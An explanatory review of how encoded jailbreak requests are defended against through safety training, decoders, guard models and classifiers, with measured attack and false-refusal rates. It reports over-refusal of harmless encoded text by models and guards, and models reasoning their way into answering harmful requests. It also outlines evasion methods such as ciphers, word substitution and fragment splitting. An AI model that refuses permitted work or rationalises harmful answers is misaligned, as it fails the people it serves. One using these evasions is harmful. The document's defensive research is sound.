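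## Filters and safety training against encoded requests

Developers can defend against encoded requests by training the model itself, or by adding a filter that reads the request, the answer or both. Filters trained on many kinds of encoding have blocked most known ciphers while refusing very few ordinary requests. Defenses that relied on instructions alone did much worse, either letting most attacks through or blocking nearly all encoded text. Few studies measure how often defenses refuse harmless encoded requests, and their results range from 0% to 99%.

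### Safety training on encoded requests

If refusals fail because safety training left out encoded text, developers can add examples that pair encoded harmful requests with refusals. OpenAI may have done this in 2023, which would explain why the June version of GPT-4 refused nearly every Base64 request. But training on one code may not protect a model against another, and 20 transformations can be stacked in thousands of ways.

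Safety training also needs harmless requests in the same encodings as the harmful ones. Without them, a model could do perfectly in training by refusing anything that looks encoded, whether or not it could decode the request.

Ordinary safety training partly carries over to encoded text. In their homoglyph study, Zhang and colleagues tested three stages of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published their training recipe and released a copy after each stage. All three copies started from the same pretrained model, so the differences between them come from the later training. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on matching themes each copy refused.

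| Stage of training | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Homoglyphs: harmful refused | Homoglyphs: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 100% | 45% | 99% | 79% |
| Preferences between answers | 96% | 17% | 90% | 61% |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 96% | 16% | 94% | 48% |

The difference between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests measures how well it tells them apart. Over the three stages, this difference grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in homoglyph text. Both improved by about the same amount, so homoglyph text was still 34 points behind at the end.

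Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. Tülu's developers had aimed for this by adding safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. A test with only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement. The model's refusal rate for harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance.

How often a model refuses harmless text also depends on the encoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmless requests written in homoglyphs but 41% of those written in mathematical symbols that look like bold letters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 33% and 9%. The prompt that introduced the text as encoded also raised Llama's refusals of unaltered harmless requests from 10% to 83%, but it made almost no difference to Qwen's. All these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the format may cause fewer refusals in larger ones.

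### Reasoning about safety after decoding

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to apply written safety rules as it reasons. Once the model has written out the decoded request, the rules apply to it as they would to any other text, so the method doesn't depend on a list of known codes.

There is some evidence that training models to reason from safety guidelines generalizes better than training them simply to refuse. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025) reports that refusal-trained models cope poorly with attacks unlike those in their training, and that models trained to reason from guidelines do significantly better. The paper attributes the difference to superficial shortcuts that models learn from plain refusal training. A shortcut based on how a request looks in English would not work on a request in cipher.

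The language a model reasons in may also matter for translated requests. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* argues, as an interpretation of its results rather than a proof, that safety reasoning taught only in English can fail when a model reasons in the language of the prompt. Translating the training examples, including their reasoning, narrowed the gap. A model that decodes a cipher into English and then reasons in English would avoid the mismatch.

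Some models refuse before they finish decoding. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* tested models on decrypting texts in easy ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted 71% of harmless texts exactly but only 46% of harmful instructions, while GPT-4o's rate fell by just 6 points. The paper treats early refusal as a flaw and argues that a model should decode the text, work out what the user wants and then respond with care, since someone may have a good reason to ask what a suspicious message says.

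Refusals also make decoding ability harder to measure. If a model refuses to decrypt harmful text, its decoding rate on that text will understate how much it can read. In the two-factor model, some refusals would then be counted as decoding failures.

Training a model to reason does not by itself ensure that it will refuse harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code could reason their way into answering such requests, for example by assuming that the user had good intentions, even though none of that training was harmful. A model that decodes a request perfectly could still justify answering it in the same way.

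Wang, Tang and colleagues accept in *More Thinking, Less Talking* that explicit safety reasoning makes models more robust, but warn that it can expose harmful information and reveal how the model makes its safety decisions. When a request is encoded, the reasoning might contain the decoded text and part of an answer even if the final reply is a refusal. Developers who show the reasoning to users would need to screen it as well as the reply.

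Nor did reasoning make any model in Ri and colleagues' plain-text tests better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

### Decoding a request before a filter reads it

A small guard model may be unable to read Base64 even though the model it protects can. One solution is to decode the request with an ordinary program first. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter built for speed, does this because Base64 text otherwise looks much like harmless text to its compact model. The program searches for runs of characters that Base64 uses, but ordinary English words can also match because they contain the same letters. A match is therefore only a reason to try decoding, and the filter still has to judge the result.

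*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a decoder for three encodings in front of LlamaGuard, an open guard model with 8 billion parameters. The decoder first tries to decode the text as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the text is in Zulu and, if so, translates it into English. Otherwise it tries every Caesar shift until a language detector recognises English. The researchers also trained the guard on examples of ten attacks, including these three encodings. The table shows how many harmful requests the guard blocked before and after both changes.

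| Encoding | Original guard | With decoder and training |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

The increase in false alarms looked small, from 0.13% to 1.12% on 2,000 harmless requests. But all these requests were in plain English, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless encoded text might set off the filter more often.

Their other results give a reason to expect this. Across all ten attacks, the original guard blocked 57.7% of requests. Adding only the decoder raised this to 76.2%, adding only the training to 92.3%, and adding both to 94.1%. To reach 92.3% without the decoder, the trained guard must have blocked at least about 74% of the encoded requests, even if it caught every request from the other seven attacks.

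The guard's additional training consisted entirely of attacks labelled unsafe, with no harmless examples in any format. It may have learned to read the encodings, but a simpler explanation is that it learned to treat all encoded text as unsafe. Testing it on harmless requests in Base64 would show which explanation is correct.

The test also favored the trained guard because the same underlying requests appeared in training and testing, though disguised differently. Yang and colleagues did not hold any attack out of training, so their results do not show how the guard would handle an unfamiliar cipher. The decoder undoes only one encoding per request, so it would not fully decode a request with stacked encodings.

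### Keeping the original text as well

A decoder can also remove evidence that the guard would have detected. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Blind, Not Weak* when they tested decoding on two open models that accept text and images. They disguised 100 HarmBench requests in eleven ways. Five were text encodings, including Base64, mathematical notation and computer code, and six put the request in an image. A request counted as broken if any of the eleven attacks succeeded.

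The researchers compared three versions of the defence. In the first, a guard screened the input as it arrived. In the second, the target model transcribed any image and restated the request in plain language, and the guard screened that restatement. The third added re-screening, in which the guard also checked the text from before the restatement.

The table shows results for one of the targets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of harmless requests refused. Without a guard, the figures were 89% and 26%.

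| Guard | Guard alone | With decoding | With decoding and re-screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% / 48% | 68% / 62% | 43% / 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% / 49% | 68% / 62% | 50% / 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% / 65% | 71% / 59% | 63% / 85% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 66% / 29% | 78% / 33% | 49% / 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% / 44% | 81% / 47% | 58% / 62% |

The harmless requests came from a benchmark of safe requests that models tend to refuse, so these refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. They are more useful for comparing the three versions than for predicting how often a deployed system would refuse.

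The researchers tested each added step on every pairing of five guards with two target models, which gave ten comparisons per step. Because some of these would look significant by chance, they required a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. None of the ten improvements from decoding met this threshold, while eight of the ten from re-screening did.

That verdict depends on one attack, which hid requests in computer code. Decoding raised its success rate from 36% to 52%, and re-screening brought it down to 32%. LlamaGuard-3 blocked 94% of these requests as code but only 21% after the target model restated them in plain language. When the researchers excluded this attack, nine of the ten improvements from decoding passed the threshold, but only two of those from re-screening did. Decoding therefore seems to help against most of the encodings, provided the guard also sees the original.

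Together, the two steps lowered attack success in all ten comparisons, by 17 to 37 points, and every reduction passed the stricter threshold. Refusals of harmless requests also rose in all ten, by 4 to 35 points. The lowest attack success rate in the main tests was still 43%, with a guard that led to refusals of 83% of harmless requests. A repeat on 100 new harmful requests gave similar results.

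Guards that read only text could not detect these attacks until they were given transcriptions of the images, but the transcriptions also revealed how readily some guards flag harmless requests. With transcriptions, LlamaGuard-3's block rate rose by 70 percentage points on attacks and 9 points on harmless requests, while WildGuard's rose by 84 and 69 points.

### Guards as capable as the model they protect

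A guard that can read encoded text needs no separate decoder. Huang and colleagues tested this with their invented codes, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target. One guard screened the conversation before Claude answered and another screened it afterwards. Both were ordinary chat models instructed to flag unsafe content. The attack had six attempts at each HarmBench request, and the researchers also sent 100 clearly harmless requests in code, once each.

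| Guard model | Attack success | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

Safety-capability parity predicts that the two weaker guards will fail and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matches the target model's capability, will do much better. The weaker guards did fail. Haiku stopped the attacks only by flagging almost all encoded text, and GPT-4o-mini lowered the success rate by just 9 points. But Sonnet's greater capability removed the false alarms without stopping many more attacks, as the success rate fell by only 10 points.

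The trial therefore shows that a guard as capable as the target is not sufficient. A guard that can decode a request may still fail to detect the harm in it, for the same reasons the target does. The matching guard was also expensive, since each request required three calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of one.

The small drop, from 73.8% to 63.8%, may understate how often the guard worked, because one miss in six attempts was enough for the attack to succeed. If all requests were equally hard, the drop would mean that the guard stopped about 22% of otherwise successful answers. If, without the guard, some requests succeeded on every attempt and the others never did, the figure would be about 72%. Either way, an attacker who can keep trying new codes gets past such a guard on most requests.

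### Classifiers trained on encoded examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained to detect harmful exchanges, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. A language model without safety training uses the list to generate example requests and answers. The researchers then rewrite these examples in many ways, including translation, paraphrase, known jailbreaks and combinations of these.

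One classifier screens the request. It is also trained to block attempts to set up a code or to disguise the answer so that it can't be understood without the request. A second classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers was too strict for practical use, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They tried encodings among many other methods, but nobody won the full prize, which required getting answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method.

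A later version of the classifiers kept most of the protection with much smaller drawbacks. It guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also required 23.7% more computation.

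These tests are unusually relevant to encodings because the attempts included ciphers, translations and combinations of methods, and the held-out set of 5,681 attempts used methods and transformations absent from the classifiers' training examples. The researchers also discarded any attempt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the classifiers got no credit for blocking text that the target couldn't have used. However, the published success rate combines all kinds of attack, so it does not show how well the classifiers handled ciphers alone.

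Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers with different numbers of transformations. Detection generally improved as they added more, which suggests that training on a varied set of transformations protects against some that are not included in the training data.

The results weaken the case that a classifier must be as capable as the model it protects, because specialised training can make up for a moderate gap. The later classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they protected, yet they blocked more attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it was only prompted to act as a guard. Larger classifiers still did better than smaller ones trained on the same data.

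### Reading the answer together with the request

A filter that reads only the model's answer can miss harm when the answer's meaning depends on the request. If the request tells the model to write "plants" for "letters" and "water" for "post", then the answer "water the plants" looks like gardening advice when read alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers were using such disguises against the earlier classifiers. Other attackers had split a request into harmless-looking fragments that the model put back together.

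One solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together while the model is still writing. Fragments of a split request often become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them, and substituted words in the answer are easier to interpret alongside the instructions that introduced them. Base64 does not need an exchange classifier, because anyone can decode it without seeing the request.

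Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so later versions used a lighter check first and sent only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check was a probe that reads the internal activity of the protected model. The probe adds almost no compute because it reuses computation the model has already done. It may also avoid part of the parity problem, since it draws on whatever the protected model has decoded. Cunningham and colleagues did not test the probe separately on ciphers.

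People trying to break each version had to get it to answer eight forbidden questions. The table counts serious failures, meaning methods that drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Compute figures are relative to the earlier classifiers.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
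| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

All three newer systems had fewer serious failures per attempt than the earlier classifiers, but the counts are so small that chance could explain the difference for any one of them. The reduction in computation is much clearer. Anthropic measured the final version's refusal rate on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting the classifier's decisions affect users.

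### Known ciphers against deployed classifiers

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct test of encodings against filters in use. With 25 harmful biology requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's deployed classifier blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks nearly every time, including some that combined several methods. More complexity did not reliably help an attack get through, and the classifier still blocked many of the jailbreaks that reduced the models' accuracy the most.

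One complex cipher was a clear exception, getting through the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, although the cipher reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. The rate for each model is imprecise because it is based on only 25 requests, of which 13 to 23 got through. One of the stronger automated attacks passed the classifier 92% to 100% of the time with little loss of accuracy.

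Zhu and colleagues counted every exchange that the classifier did not block, which could include refusals and garbled replies. This matters most for the hardest ciphers, which models are most likely to misread. The 52% to 92% range is therefore an upper limit on how often the cipher produced a harmful answer.

The low refusal rates on ordinary traffic are weak evidence of how filters treat harmless encoded requests, because few people send them. If one request in 10,000 were harmless and encoded, a classifier that blocked every one of them would add only 0.01 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. Some of these refusals are deliberate, since the 2025 classifiers learned to block attempts to set up coded communication. They can still interfere with legitimate work. *Base64Bench* left out three Claude models because of refusals and filters. To measure how often filters block harmless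 encoded requests, developers would have to test them with such requests in a range of codes and report how many get through.
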